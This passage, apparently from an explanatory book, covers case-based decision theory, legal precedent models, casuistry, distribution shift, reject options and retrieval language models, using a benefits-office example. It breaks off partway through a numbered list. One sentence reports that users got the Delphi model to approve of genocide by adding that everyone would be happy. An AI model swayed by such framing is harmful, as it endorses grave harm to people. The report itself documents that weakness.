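Case 4 lowers the score for refusing but doesn't raise the score for granting, although a bad refusal might seem like some evidence that granting would have been better. The theory can allow for this by adding hypothetical cases. In the book's example, Jane takes road A to the airport, arrives on time, and learns on the way that road B was closed. She can add an imagined case in which she took road B and arrived late. But Jane has good information about the road she didn't take, while the official has none about how granting case 4 would have turned out.

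In this basic version, an act that nobody has tried scores zero. That is often unrealistic, because someone looking at an apartment will think of other apartments they have rented in the same neighbourhood. The book therefore also allows for similarity between acts and between whole cases. For example, someone who has used drinks machines and is using a sandwich machine for the first time will expect the button beside a picture of a sandwich to produce a sandwich. No remembered case had that result, so the person has to adapt the old result as well as recall it.

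### How good a result has to be

In case-based decision theory, unlike in standard decision theory, adding the same amount to every utility can change which act a person chooses, because acts differ in how many similar past cases they have. Gilboa and Schmeidler treat zero utility as the person's aspiration level, the point at which a result is good enough.

Suppose somebody has chosen one act ten times, with a payoff of 1 each time, and another twice, with a payoff of 4 each time, in cases that are all equally similar to the present one. With an aspiration level of 0, the first act scores 10 and the second scores 8, so the person keeps choosing the worse act out of habit. With an aspiration level of 2, the scores are 10 × (1 − 2) = −10 and 2 × (4 − 2) = 4, so the person switches to the second act.

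A high aspiration level can also do harm. If the official regards any result below 8 as disappointing, refusing N scores −6.07 and granting scores −6.34, even though similar grants have turned out better on average than similar refusals. Refusing scores higher because the office has fewer similar refusals on record to lower the score. If the office could also pay N provisionally, which it has never done, that option would score 0, higher than either.

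Someone who follows the rule therefore tries new acts only while the familiar ones disappoint. Once an act is good enough, they may stay with it indefinitely without finding out whether another is better. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) showed in *Case-Based Optimization* that a person can escape this trap by adjusting the aspiration level in a realistic but ambitious way. Roughly, the level should move towards the best average result so far, but start high or occasionally rise above that average. The person then ends up choosing only the acts that are best on average, provided the same problem recurs often enough. That condition fails in a changing environment, where, as Gilboa and Schmeidler point out, what someone learns by experimenting may be obsolete before they can use it.

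A simpler remedy is to divide each act's score by the total similarity of its cases, which gives a weighted average. This removes the effect of the number of past trials, but also the effect of how remote the cases are overall. Application L was sixty days late, and its similarity to every stored case is below 0.18. Yet granting L averages 2.19, while granting F, which has much closer cases, averages 0.87. The book makes the same objection to averaging when all the remembered cases are remote.

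### The contrast with expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It starts from a list of possible "states of the world", each of which settles everything relevant to the decision. The person assigns a probability to each state and works out what each act would lead to in it:

EU(a) = sum of probability × utility of a's result, over all states

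The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated this with an omelette. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide whether to break the sixth straight into the bowl or into a separate dish, in case it is rotten. There are only two states, a fresh egg and a rotten one. The couple hiring a nanny have a harder problem, because each of their states would have to specify how every candidate would perform in every respect, and they may not think of all the ways a nanny can disappoint them.

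Case-based decision theory requires knowledge only of what has actually happened. The similarities to past cases needn't add up to 1, as probabilities must, and each act has its own set of cases. A person starts with no cases and learns by adding them, whereas in expected utility theory a person starts with all the possibilities and learns by ruling some out.

Gilboa and Schmeidler regard rules, expected utility and case-based reasoning as complementary. They think that rules best describe automatic decisions, such as stopping at a red light, and that expected utility suits decisions that are familiar but need thought, such as buying insurance. They use case-based reasoning for unfamiliar problems, such as whether to marry or to invest in a politically unstable country. In *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty*, Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson (2020) model someone who relies partly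 on general theories and partly on similar cases. This person gives more weight to the cases after an event that was unlikely under all the theories.

This claim is about how people decide in new situations and doesn't establish that they decide well. The theory takes the similarities between cases as given, but someone who can't list the ways an unfamiliar investment could go wrong may be no better at judging which past investments resemble it.

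### What the axioms require

Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002), in *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory*, proved that a person whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if they were adding up similarity-weighted utilities. These proofs imagine the same choice with different memories and put conditions on how the person's preferences change. The main ones are:

- **Order.** With any given memory, the person can rank the acts without going round in a circle.
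- **Combination.** If one set of cases favours granting, and a separate set does too, then both sets together favour granting.
- **Continuity.** No single case is so important that enough cases on the other side couldn't outweigh it.
- **Diversity.** For any few acts, there are possible memories that would rank them in any order.

Combination is the most important condition, because it makes each case contribute the same amount regardless of what else is in memory. It is also the easiest to doubt. If the official reads a hundred new files and finds that reminders made no difference to the outcomes, the official should stop treating a missing reminder as a difference between cases. Doing so changes the weight of all the earlier files.

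None of these conditions requires the similarities to be sensible. An official who gave great weight to applicants' hair colour could satisfy them all.

### Laboratory tests

In *An Experiment on Case-Based Decision Making*, Grosskopf, Sarin and Watson (2015) asked 133 people to act as monopolists in 30 unrelated markets. In each market they could produce 50, 100, 150 or 200 units. Four reports showed the profit from each choice under different market conditions. The researchers represented these conditions with symbols so that participants couldn't draw on what they already knew. Some participants also saw the current conditions and could compare them with those in the reports. The researchers measured similarity by the share of matching symbols.

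For almost all participants, the theory predicted more choices than random guessing would, and for a substantial minority it predicted more than two thirds. It did best when participants didn't learn their profits until the end. When they learned them after each choice, picking whatever had earned the highest profit in the four reports explained many participants' choices equally well. Because each market had only one report per production level, the experiment tested whether people weight results by similarity, but not whether they add up several cases.

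In *Making Case-Based Decision Theory Directly Observable*, Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues (2017) tested the theory's assumption that people add up the evidence from past cases. They gave 53 Dutch students a choice between a gamble on the price of houses in South Holland and one on the price of apartments in North Brabant. Before choosing, the students saw how much other kinds of property had risen in price. The researchers varied one of these figures until a student no longer preferred either gamble, which let them calculate how much weight the student gave that case relative to another. According to the theory, these relative weights shouldn't depend on which other cases the student sees.

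The weight students gave to one case usually didn't depend on which other cases they had seen, but there was one exception. A rise in house prices in Limburg, which borders North Brabant, favoured the North Brabant apartment, but less strongly once students had also seen a figure for apartments in Utrecht. The combination axiom rules out this kind of interaction. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that the Utrecht apartment drew attention to the type of dwelling and made a house seem less relevant. They found no such violation in a second experiment, with 23 students and cases that were easier to compare.

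In *Colour-coded decisions*, Radoc (2024) made the obvious similarity between rounds, ticket colour, irrelevant. An assistant drew balls, each worth either £20 or nothing, from a bingo cage. Some rounds had blue tickets and others yellow, but every draw came from the same cage. After five rounds of each colour, 176 participants said how much money they would accept in exchange for a ticket of one colour. Someone reasoning correctly about probability would ignore colour, whereas someone using it to judge similarity would put a higher value on the colour that had won more often.

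The participants did neither, and instead put a higher value on tickets of the colour that had won less often, apparently because they thought it was due for a win. So they remembered the cases and grouped them by colour, but drew the opposite conclusion from the one the theory predicts. Radoc concludes that the theory doesn't apply to simple decisions in which the similarity is uninformative.

People who follow case-based decision theory don't necessarily do well. Radoc reports a 2013 experiment by Ossadnik and colleagues in which the theory explained participants' choices better than four alternatives did. But the participants who followed it earned less than those who used simple rules, such as choosing the option with the highest single payoff.

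### Cases as authority

A precedent constrains later decisions even if it turned out badly. How it constrains them depends on which considerations were present and which side won. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law represent these considerations as factors, which are features of a case that each favor one side.

Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed an early program of this kind, HYPO, in the 1980s. It generated arguments for both sides of trade secret disputes, such as whether a company had misused a competitor's confidential method, but didn't decide which side should win. HYPO first cited a past case that shared important features with the dispute and had gone the way one side wanted. It then replied for the other side by pointing out differences or citing a case that had gone the other way, and finally offered a rebuttal.

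In the 1990s, Vincent Aleven and Ashley developed CATO to teach law students to argue in this way. CATO also arranged factors under more general concerns, which helped students emphasize or downplay a difference. A lawyer for F's applicant could concede that F lacks the illness that helped the applicant in case 1, but argue that this difference is unimportant because illness and flood both prevent people from posting a form.

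In the benefits office, illness is a factor for granting. Suppose a delay of more than seven days is a factor for refusing, and so is a reminder, because it means the applicant was warned.

| | Illness (for granting) | Over seven days late (for refusing) | Reminder (for refusing) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 3 | yes | yes | yes | granted |
| N | yes | yes | no | open |
| Case 4 | no | yes | no | refused |
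| F | no | yes | no | open |

The office granted case 3 despite the long delay and the reminder. N has the same excuse and long delay, but no reminder. N is at least as strong for the applicant on every factor, so the office can't refuse it without contradicting its decision in case 3. Lawyers call this an a fortiori argument.

### Following and distinguishing a precedent

The philosopher John Horty gave precise accounts of when a precedent binds. In his result model of 2004, it binds only in a fortiori situations such as N's. His later reason model also takes account of the reason that the earlier court gave. The earlier decision shows that this reason outweighs all the factors on the losing side, and a later court must not contradict any such ranking. The official can apply the model as follows:

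1. List the factors in the new application and the side each one favours.
2. Look for old decisions whose stated reason also applies to the new application.
3. For each one, check whether the new application has a factor for the other side that the old case lacked.
4. If it has none, follow the old decision.
5. If it has one, either follow the old decision anyway or distinguish it, by ruling that the new factor changes the outcome.
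6. Before distinguishing, check that the new ruling doesn't contradict the ranking from any other case.
7. Record the decision and the reason for it, which will bind later officials too.

If the office granted case 3 because of the illness, its decision implies the ranking

{illness} > {long delay, reminder}

Refusing N because of the delay would imply {long delay} > {illness}. That contradicts the first ranking, because an illness that outweighs a long delay and a reminder together must outweigh the delay alone.

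The two models differ when the winning side had more in its favour than the court relied on. Suppose the applicant in case 3 had also telephoned before the deadline. N's applicant didn't, so N would be weaker in one respect, and under the result model the official could refuse it. But if the office had given illness as its only reason in case 3, the official would still have to grant N under the reason model.

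F has exactly the same recorded factors as case 4, so precedent requires the official to refuse it unless they accept the flood as a new factor for granting. Case 4 had a long delay and no excuse, so it doesn't show whether a flood outweighs a long delay. If the official accepts the new factor, they may therefore grant F, which implies {flood} > {long delay}, or refuse it, which implies the reverse, without contradicting an earlier decision.

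Horty's models don't explain when an official may add a factor. If any difference were enough, precedents would never bind, because every application differs from every other in some way. The official could say that F's applicant lives on a different street. The last step limits this somewhat, because an official who excuses F because of the flood must also excuse the next flood victim who is equally late, unless that application has another factor against it. But an official willing to make a silly commitment could still add an irrelevant factor.

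The seven-day cutoff also affects the result. F was nine days late and case 4 was twelve. If the office compared the actual number of days, F would be slightly stronger for the applicant than case 4, and case 4 would no longer require a refusal. Case 3, at ten days, would still require the official to grant N.

### Why the methods disagree about F

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule gives F these scores:

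| Case | Decision | Result | Similarity to F | Similarity × result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | granted | 8 | 0.37 | 2.96 |
| 2 | refused | 5 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| 3 | granted | 6 | 0.32 | 1.94 |
| 4 | refused | −4 | 0.77 | −3.08 |
| 5 | granted | −6 | 0.63 | −3.75 |

Granting scores 1.15 and refusing scores −1.08, so the official should grant F. Copying the nearest case, case 4, however, leads to a refusal. Precedent also requires a refusal until someone accepts the flood as a factor.

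All three methods use the same five files, so the disagreement isn't about the facts. Copying the nearest case and following precedent both ignore the bad result of case 4, but only following precedent has a justification for this. An office may owe it to applicants to treat like cases alike, and applicants need to be able to predict its decisions. These reasons apply even when the earlier decision was a mistake.

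The flood has no effect on F's scores, although the decision they lead to may seem more humane. An applicant who was nine days late for no reason would get the same scores. Granting scores higher because two past grants to people who were ill turned out well. Without cases 1 and 3, granting F would score −3.75 and the official would refuse.

Adding a column for floods doesn't help much. F then differs from all five old cases in one more respect, and the scores become 1.32 for granting and −0.31 for refusing. Granting still scores higher, but no stored case shows what happens when an office accepts a flood as an excuse.

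An official could use both approaches, first checking which decisions the precedents permit and then choosing among those decisions by their results. For N, the precedents permit only a grant. For F, they permit either decision once the flood counts as a factor. The official then has to judge the excuse with little guidance from the files.

### Casuistry

Casuistry is moral reasoning that starts from cases instead of principles. The word has been an insult since the seventeenth century, when Blaise Pascal accused Jesuit casuists of finding excuses for almost anything. Albert Jonsen, a bioethicist, and Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher, defended the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked with an American commission on human subjects research in the 1970s. They reported that its members usually agreed about particular kinds of research but disagreed about the principles that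 justified their conclusions.

A casuist begins with a paradigm case, in which almost everyone agrees what is right. For instance, someone who has borrowed a thing should return it when the owner asks. The casuist then changes the circumstances step by step, considering each time whether the original maxim still applies or another has become more important. In an example from Plato, the borrowed thing is a weapon and its owner has gone mad. Conclusions become less certain as cases get further from any paradigm.

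Critics object that the choice of paradigm case decides the result. For example, when asked whether doctors may remove a feeding tube from a permanently unconscious patient, someone who compares this to switching off a ventilator will probably say yes, while someone who compares it to withholding food from a hungry person will say no. The cases don't determine which comparison is better. John Arras, a philosopher sympathetic to casuistry, raised difficulties of this kind in *Getting Down to Cases* (1991).

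F presents the same difficulty. If the official starts from case 1, in which illness held up the applicant, the flood looks like another genuine obstacle. Starting from case 4 makes F look like another long delay by a healthy person.

A casuist can reply that nobody has to choose a single paradigm. The official can compare F with both cases and ask why illness was an excuse. This is sensible, but an answer such as "people shouldn't lose benefits because of events they couldn't prevent" is a principle. Horty's models make it harder to choose a convenient paradigm because the official has to check every precedent, but they still leave some choice because someone has to draw up the list of factors.

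The commission's experience is good evidence that people can agree on cases without agreeing on theory. It is weaker evidence that their judgements were correct, because people from the same society may make the same mistakes.

### Machines that judge from precedents

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, was an early attempt to have a language model make everyday moral judgements. Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues trained it on about 1.7 million judgements that people had made about short descriptions of behaviour. Its answers could change with the circumstances. For example, it accepted killing a bear to save a child but not to please a child. But users soon found that Delphi would approve of genocide if they added that everybody would be happy as a result.

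Delphi stored these judgements only in its weights, so a user who disagreed with a verdict couldn't see which judgements had led to it or argue that those cases were different from the one in question.

In *Case Repositories* (2023), K. J. Kevin Feng, Amy Zhang and colleagues proposed keeping the cases separate. They would collect questions that people might put to an AI system, such as requests for legal advice, and ask experts which features should affect the response. A language model would vary those features to produce more cases, and people would judge what the system should do in each. The features experts name resemble factors, and varying them systematically would help show where people's judgements change.

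Developers also use cases to explain written rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how the company's models should behave, illustrates many of its principles with sample requests and better and worse replies. Such examples can clarify a vague rule, but they don't answer Goodman's question, because a model could still imitate the wrong feature of an example.

A repository of this kind records what people approved of, but not what happened after a system acted on their judgement. Its cases can therefore serve as authorities, but they are not evidence of what works. If people misjudge the consequences of some kind of legal advice, a system that follows their judgement faithfully will repeat the mistake.

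*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) mentions work by Morgan Gray and colleagues, who used language models to identify factors in legal texts, discover new ones, and estimate how strong they are. F requires discovering factors. A program that read the applicant's letter could suggest a column for floods, but the office would still have to decide whether a flood is an excuse.

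Fungwacharakorn and colleagues studied credit card applications using a formal method that treats old cases as competing arguments. The method describes applications using ten factors, such as a limited credit history or a long and stable employment record. An old case is relevant only if the new application has all of the old case's factors. The method starts from a default decision, which a relevant case with the opposite decision can defeat. A more specific relevant case can then defeat that case.

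In their example, a bank rejected an applicant with a limited credit history. It approved another who had a limited history and insufficient income but a long and stable employment record. A new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. The approval isn't relevant because two of its factors, insufficient income and stable employment, are absent from the new case. The earlier rejection therefore determines the outcome.

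This method ignores which side a factor favours, so its results can differ from those of Horty's models. If the benefits office's default is to grant, as in case 5, the method's result for N is a refusal. Case 3 included a reminder and N doesn't, so case 3 isn't relevant, and nothing defeats the refusal in case 4. In Horty's models, the missing reminder makes N a stronger case for the applicant.

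The researchers wanted to apply the method to old cases in ordinary prose, without anyone first listing their factors. They had a language model read each old case, decide whether it was relevant, and pick out its factors. Fixed rules then worked out the decision. For comparison, they also put all the cases into a single prompt and asked the model to decide, either with or without instructions on how to argue. They ran 50 sets of ten old cases, most of which had randomly assigned decisions. These are the percentages of answers from GPT-4o that matched the formal method, first with rejection as the default and then with approval:

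| Factors in the new application | Single prompt | Single prompt with instructions | Language model plus fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54 / 60 | 64 / 54 | 24 / 46 |
| 8 | 46 / 62 | 52 / 48 | 74 / 66 |
| 10 | 18 / 80 | 28 / 44 | 98 / 96 |

The combination of model and rules did very well with ten factors and worse than a coin toss with six. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the other model, showed much the same pattern. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that fixed rules become more important as the number of factors increases. But the improvement comes at least partly from the design of the test. When an application has all ten factors, every old case is relevant, so a model that always answers "relevant" will be right. With six factors, only about one old case in sixteen is relevant, and the models tended to accept cases that weren't.

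With a single prompt, the models sometimes counted the factors for and against the applicant, even after the researchers had told them not to. This counted as a failure to follow the method, though a bank might consider it a reasonable way to decide. The scores measure agreement with one formal method on invented cases, without repayment records to show whether a decision was good. Both models were well behind the best available when the study appeared in December 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of what newer models can do. The study also didn't include an application like F, because every new application used only the ten factors that the researchers had already listed.

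## What makes a situation new

Application F is new because the office never recorded floods. Applications can also be new in other ways, and what helps with one kind of novelty may not help with another.

| What is new | Example | Distance to the nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs lie far from every stored case | L, which came sixty days late | 4.8 |
| The same inputs now have a different right answer | An application identical to case 3, after a statute limits the illness excuse to delays of seven days | 0 |
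| A feature that matters was never recorded | F, which a flood delayed | 0.3 |
| The best act is one that no stored case contains | Paying N part of the benefit | 0.7 |

The distances come from the earlier formula for retrieving cases. Only L is far from everything on file.

In machine learning, "distribution shift" usually means that the inputs or the right answers have changed. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to any given input stays the same, as when an office that used to see short delays starts to see long ones. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, study the opposite situation, posterior drift, in which the inputs are distributed as before but the right answers may differ, as with the new statute. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) allows for such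 cases by defining novelty as a difference between two environments, which can exist even when an observer sees no change.

An unrecorded feature can cause mistakes with or without a shift. If floods are as common as ever, F comes from the same distribution as the old cases, but the table doesn't distinguish it from other late applications. In an unusually wet year, more of the healthy applicants would have a good excuse for applying late, and the office would see posterior drift. This theory mostly doesn't cover new acts, because it usually fixes the possible answers in advance.

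### Making the premise exact

Case-based reasoning relies on the premise that similar problems have similar solutions. One way to make this exact is to assume that the right answer changes by at most K per unit of distance. For any two problems x and y,

|answer(x) − answer(y)| ≤ K × distance(x, y)

If y is the nearest stored case and has the right answer, copying that answer to x gives an error of at most K times the distance between x and y. This limit is 0.7K for N and 4.8K for L, which is almost seven times as large.

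Suppose the answer is how well a grant would turn out, on the office's scale from −10 to 10. Cases 1 and 5 are 1.1 apart, and their grants turned out 14 points apart, so K must be at least 14/1.1 = 12.7. If K is 12.7, the result of granting N could differ from case 1's result of 8 by up to 8.9 points, which puts it anywhere from −0.9 to 10. Case 1 is therefore weak support for granting N.

The nearest case to L is case 4, a refusal at a distance of 4.8. The office's two refusals are 1.8 apart and their results differ by 9 points, so K is at least 5 for refusals. The error for L could be 5 × 4.8 = 24 points, which is more than the whole scale. Unless the official knows something else about long delays, they can't use case 4 to predict how refusing L would turn out.

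The premise fails at sharp thresholds. If the law allows a delay of seven days but not eight, two applications only 0.1 apart have opposite answers. If the office measured delays in minutes, applications on either side of the limit could be arbitrarily close, so no value of K would be large enough. The errors are limited to applications near the threshold. An office with files for delays of two and nine days would wrongly refuse an application at seven days, because nine is nearer than two, but it would decide correctly at three days or twenty.

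In *Credible Case-Based Inference Using Similarity Profiles*, Eyke Hüllermeier replaces the single number K with a curve he calls a similarity profile. For each level of similarity between problems, the curve gives the lowest similarity that their solutions can have. A program estimates the curve from its stored cases. It then uses each case to rule out any solution to the new problem that differs too much from that case's solution, and keeps the rest as candidates. These can include solutions that no stored case contains.

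The curve describes the pair whose solutions differ most at each level of similarity between problems, so one pair with very different solutions weakens every inference at that level. In data on cars' fuel consumption, a fairly small number of such pairs lowered the curve. Keeping a separate curve for each case prevents an unusual car from weakening inferences drawn from typical ones, but the program then needs more cases to reach the same confidence.

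Hüllermeier proves that the candidates omit the right solution with a probability of at most

2m/(n + 1)

where n is the number of stored cases and m is the number of bands into which the program divides the similarity scale. With five bands, a program needs 199 cases to be right at least 95% of the time. For the benefits office's five cases, the limit is 10/6, which is more than 1 and so guarantees nothing.

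A poor measure of similarity doesn't weaken this guarantee, but it makes the sets of candidates larger and less useful. The proof assumes that old and new problems come independently from the same unchanging source. *A probabilistic approach to case-based inference* (Anthony and Ratsaby, 2015) avoids choosing the bands in advance and gives limits that depend on the particular case base. It also models the cases as coming from a single source, so neither result covers an office whose applications or laws have changed.

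### Old cases when the inputs shift

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, studied how much old cases help when the inputs shift but the right answers don't. They analysed the excess error of the k-nearest-neighbour method, which takes a majority vote among the k closest cases. Excess error is how much more often a method is wrong than the best possible method based on the same features. They assume a condition much like the one with K, applied to the probability that "grant" is the right answer.

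Old cases help less when they are scarce near the new ones. The transfer exponent, γ, measures this scarcity by comparing the share of old applications with the share of new ones inside a small circle around a new application. If the old share is always at least some fixed fraction of the new share, however small the circle, γ is 0. A larger γ means that the old share can fall faster relative to the new share as the circle shrinks. If some new applications fall where there are no old ones, γ is infinite.

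In a simple version with one feature, such as days late, and new applications spread fairly evenly over its range, the guaranteed limit on excess error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1/(3 + γ))

where n is the number of old cases. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so the last column below gives only rough sizes.

| γ | Old cases needed to halve the limit | New decided cases worth as much as 10,000 old ones |
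|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 times as many | 10,000 |
| 1 | 16 times as many | 1,000 |
| 3 | 64 times as many | 100 |
| infinite | no number is enough | about 1 |

Old cases therefore remain useful even if few of them are of the kinds that are now common, but the office may need many more old cases. Kpotufe and Martinet also prove that, in the worst case, no method could improve on these rates, even if it used exact knowledge of how common each kind of application was before and after the shift. Collecting undecided new applications therefore wouldn't improve the worst-case rates, but a few decided ones might help a great deal.

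One office's records can be useful to a second office even if the second office's records are of little use to the first. Records of delays from one day to a year could help an office that sees only short delays, but that office's records wouldn't help much with long delays.

If the old applications were all at most twelve days late and some new ones are sixty days late, γ is infinite. But if only 2% of the new applications are that late, another of Kpotufe and Martinet's results implies that a method that treats them separately can keep their contribution to the excess error to two percentage points. The office may find that acceptable, but it doesn't help the official decide L, which is one of the 2%.

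### When the right answers change

These guarantees depend on the old answers still being right. Kpotufe and Martinet also consider the case where the probability that "grant" is right has changed by up to ε for any given application. In the simple version, this adds 4ε to the limit on excess error, and adding more old cases does not reduce it. A change of five percentage points could add twenty points to the limit. If a statute reverses answers that used to be certain, ε is 1 and the limit allows any error rate.

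No method can tell from old files alone whether their answers still apply. Suppose an office knows that a new statute has either left all its answers unchanged or reversed them all. The old files are the same in both situations, however many there are, so any method that uses only the files will make the same decisions in both. Every decision that is right in one situation is wrong in the other, so the method will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

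Researchers can prove useful guarantees if they add assumptions about the old and new answers and have some cases decided after the change. Cai and Wei found the best achievable rate for posterior drift and a nearest-neighbour method that reaches it by weighting old and new cases differently. Liu, Li and Shang (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, show that when both distributions are smooth, the best rate depends on how smooth each one is. The benefits official can learn the new rule more simply by reading the statute.

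### Declining to answer

A program can also decline to answer and pass the problem to a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to decline. In novelty rejection, the new input is too different from the earlier examples. In ambiguity rejection, the program can't reliably tell which answer is right, even if it has seen many similar inputs.

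For novelty rejection, a separate filter can check each application before the program decides it. With a threshold of 1, the filter would let N through and send L to the official. Such a filter works with any method of deciding, and its reason for stopping an application is easy to see. But it can't learn from the program's mistakes, because it doesn't use the program's answers. Ambiguity rejection usually does, for example by checking whether the vote among the nearest cases was close.

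If the threshold is too low, the official is left with nearly all the work, but a threshold that is too high lets bad comparisons through. The office can use the earlier error limit to choose the threshold. If it can tolerate an error of 4 points and K is 12.7, the threshold should be 4/12.7, or about 0.31, which would send even N to the official.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed, sets a threshold without anyone having to know K. The program produces a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. A common version works as follows:

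1. Choose a score for how strange an answer would be for a given application, such as the distance to the nearest stored case with that answer.
2. Set aside n other cases whose right answers are known, and calculate the score of each one's right answer.
3. Rank these scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff.
4. For a new application, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

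This requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The score of the new application's right answer is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 scores, so it exceeds the cutoff at most 10% of the time. With fewer than nine cases set aside, no score can serve as that cutoff, so the program has to keep every answer. This applies to the benefits office, which has only five cases in all. Hüllermeier's proof uses a similar symmetry argument, and he notes its connection to "confidence machines", an early name for these methods.

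The set can also serve as a warning. If it contains both "grant" and "refuse", the program can't choose between them, and if it is empty, no case on file is close enough to support either answer. With a cutoff of 2, the set for L would be empty because the nearest refusal is 4.8 away and the nearest grant is 5.7 away.

Exchangeability fails if delays become much longer or a statute changes the answers, and the 90% guarantee then no longer holds. Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all applications, so a program could be wrong about every flood victim and still meet the target if they were fewer than a tenth of the applicants.

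### The blind spot

F is 0.3 from case 4, closer than N is to any stored case, so any distance threshold that stops F also stops N. Even the strict threshold of 0.31 would let F through. The filter has no information about the flood, so it would calculate the same distance for an applicant who had forgotten the deadline.

In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) call a state of the world novel if it differs by more than some threshold from everything met before. They define novelty in a program's observations the same way. If the world is novel but the observation isn't, they call the novelty "imperceptible", and the program can't react to it directly. F's novelty is of this kind, so a filter for it needs more information, and a better formula for the same three columns would not help.

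Ambiguity rejection might catch F, though not because of the flood. F's two nearest cases are case 4, a refusal, and case 5, a grant, while N's two nearest were both grants. A program that declined to answer when the two nearest cases had different outcomes would send F to the official and decide N itself. As Hendrickx and colleagues point out, such a conflict can be a sign that a feature is missing, and collecting more cases with the same features won't remove it. But the program would also send the official every healthy applicant who was nine days late and had no reminder. If the office's files held fifty more such applicants, all rightly refused, the nearest cases would have the same outcome and F would pass this check too.

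Some changes show up in a system's results but not in its inputs. Leake and Wilson (1999) point out that case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar solutions and that problems recur. Both assumptions can fail as users, tasks or surroundings change, so they discuss analysing a system's performance over time. A benefits office might notice that its refusals had started to turn out badly after a wet winter, or that more applicants were winning appeals after a new statute. By then it would have made some wrong decisions, and a single flood victim's case would not be enough to show a trend.

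Novelty can also be harmless, in which case an alarm wastes the official's time. Boult and colleagues simulated a cart that has to balance a pole by moving left or right. They changed the conditions without updating the assumptions of the program controlling the cart. Reasonable changes in gravity or the length of the pole didn't affect the program's performance, but an unexpected horizontal force on the cart did. L's novelty might also be harmless if the right decision is the same for every healthy applicant more than a week late. Distance measures only how unusual an application is, so the official needs another assumption, such as a value for K, to infer how large the error might be.

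The filter doesn't help with new acts either. N passes at a threshold of 1 because similar applications are on file, although none of them led to a partial benefit.

### Must reasoning from cases fail in new situations?

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. A case-based reasoner gives a new problem the solution of a similar stored case.
2. In a new situation, no stored case is similar.
3. The solution of a dissimilar case is no better than a guess.
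4. Therefore, a case-based reasoner can only guess in a new situation.

The second premise applies only to L. The other three examples are dangerous because each has a close case on file. After the new statute, for example, an application identical to case 3 matches it exactly, but the answer on file is now wrong. The argument therefore leaves out the situations in which a case-based reasoner would be confidently wrong.

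The third premise is too strong. A distant case is a poor guide only if the answer changes quickly with distance. Kpotufe and Martinet's results also show that old cases can be useful even where they are scarce. The premise is reasonable for L only because nobody in the office knows how much a long delay matters.

Defenders of case-based reasoning mostly dispute the first premise, because it covers copying but not adaptation. CHEF produced a recipe for beef and broccoli that it had never stored, and people can continue a trend beyond the examples they have learned. Schank and Leake (1989) observe that a memory that seems not to apply can still suggest a good explanation, and that people find this creative. A reasoner can also combine parts of several cases into a decision that no stored case contains. For N, the official could pay the benefit from the day the form arrived, as in a granted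 case, and refuse it for the nine days before, as in a refused case.

A case-based program needs knowledge of how to adapt a stored solution to a new problem. *Learning Adaptations for Classification* calls adaptation "arguably the most difficult process" in case-based reasoning. A program can learn how to adapt solutions by using the case difference heuristic, in which it compares two stored cases and attributes the difference in their solutions to the difference between their problems. It can then apply the same change when a new problem differs from a stored one in a similar way.

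A new problem can differ from a stored case by an amount that also separates other stored cases. An application twenty days late is outside the range of the office's files, but it is eight days later than case 4, and the files contain two pairs of cases that are eight days apart. The program could learn something from these pairs about the effect of eight extra days, although each pair also differs in whether the office sent a reminder. L is 48 days later than case 4, and no two files are more than ten days apart, so the program would have to extrapolate the adaptation as well.

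There is some experimental evidence against the claim that a case-based reasoner can only guess in new situations. Ye, Zhao, Leake and colleagues compared a case-based system that had learned to adapt its cases with a neural network that predicted the answers directly (*Applying the Case Difference Heuristic to Learn Adaptations from Deep Network Features*, 2021). The case-based system did slightly worse overall but better on novel queries. However, this is one result from a short workshop paper.

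It can also be hard to tell whether a system is adapting a case at all. Ye, Leake and Crandall (2022), in *Case Adaptation with Neural Networks*, warn that some networks meant for adaptation receive both complete cases as input. Such a network could ignore the old solution and predict the new one directly, so its success would not be evidence of adaptation.

*Combining Rules and Cases to Learn Case Adaptation* describes a system that stores its past adaptations and reuses them on similar problems. For an unfamiliar problem, it falls back on general rules, helped by records of its earlier memory searches. Its reliance on rules in the newest situations is a fair objection to using cases alone, but few designers of such systems recommend doing so.

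Adaptation and recombination can therefore help with L, if someone knows how delay matters, and with paying N part of the benefit. They can't help with F until someone records the flood, or with the statute while the program has only cases decided under the old law. A neural network trained on the same table would fail in the same ways. It would treat F as an ordinary late application and keep applying the old law until someone gave it new examples.

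## Language models that retrieve

Application F was hard to judge because the office's table had no column for floods. A language model can read the applicant's letter and any old letters the office has kept. Methods for connecting language models to stored text differ in what they store and in how that text changes the model's answer.

### The nearest-neighbour language model

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, combined these probabilities with a second set calculated from stored text. Their nearest-neighbour language model needs no further training and works as follows:

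1. A trained language model processes a collection of text. At each position, the program stores an embedding of the words so far, together with the word that actually came next.
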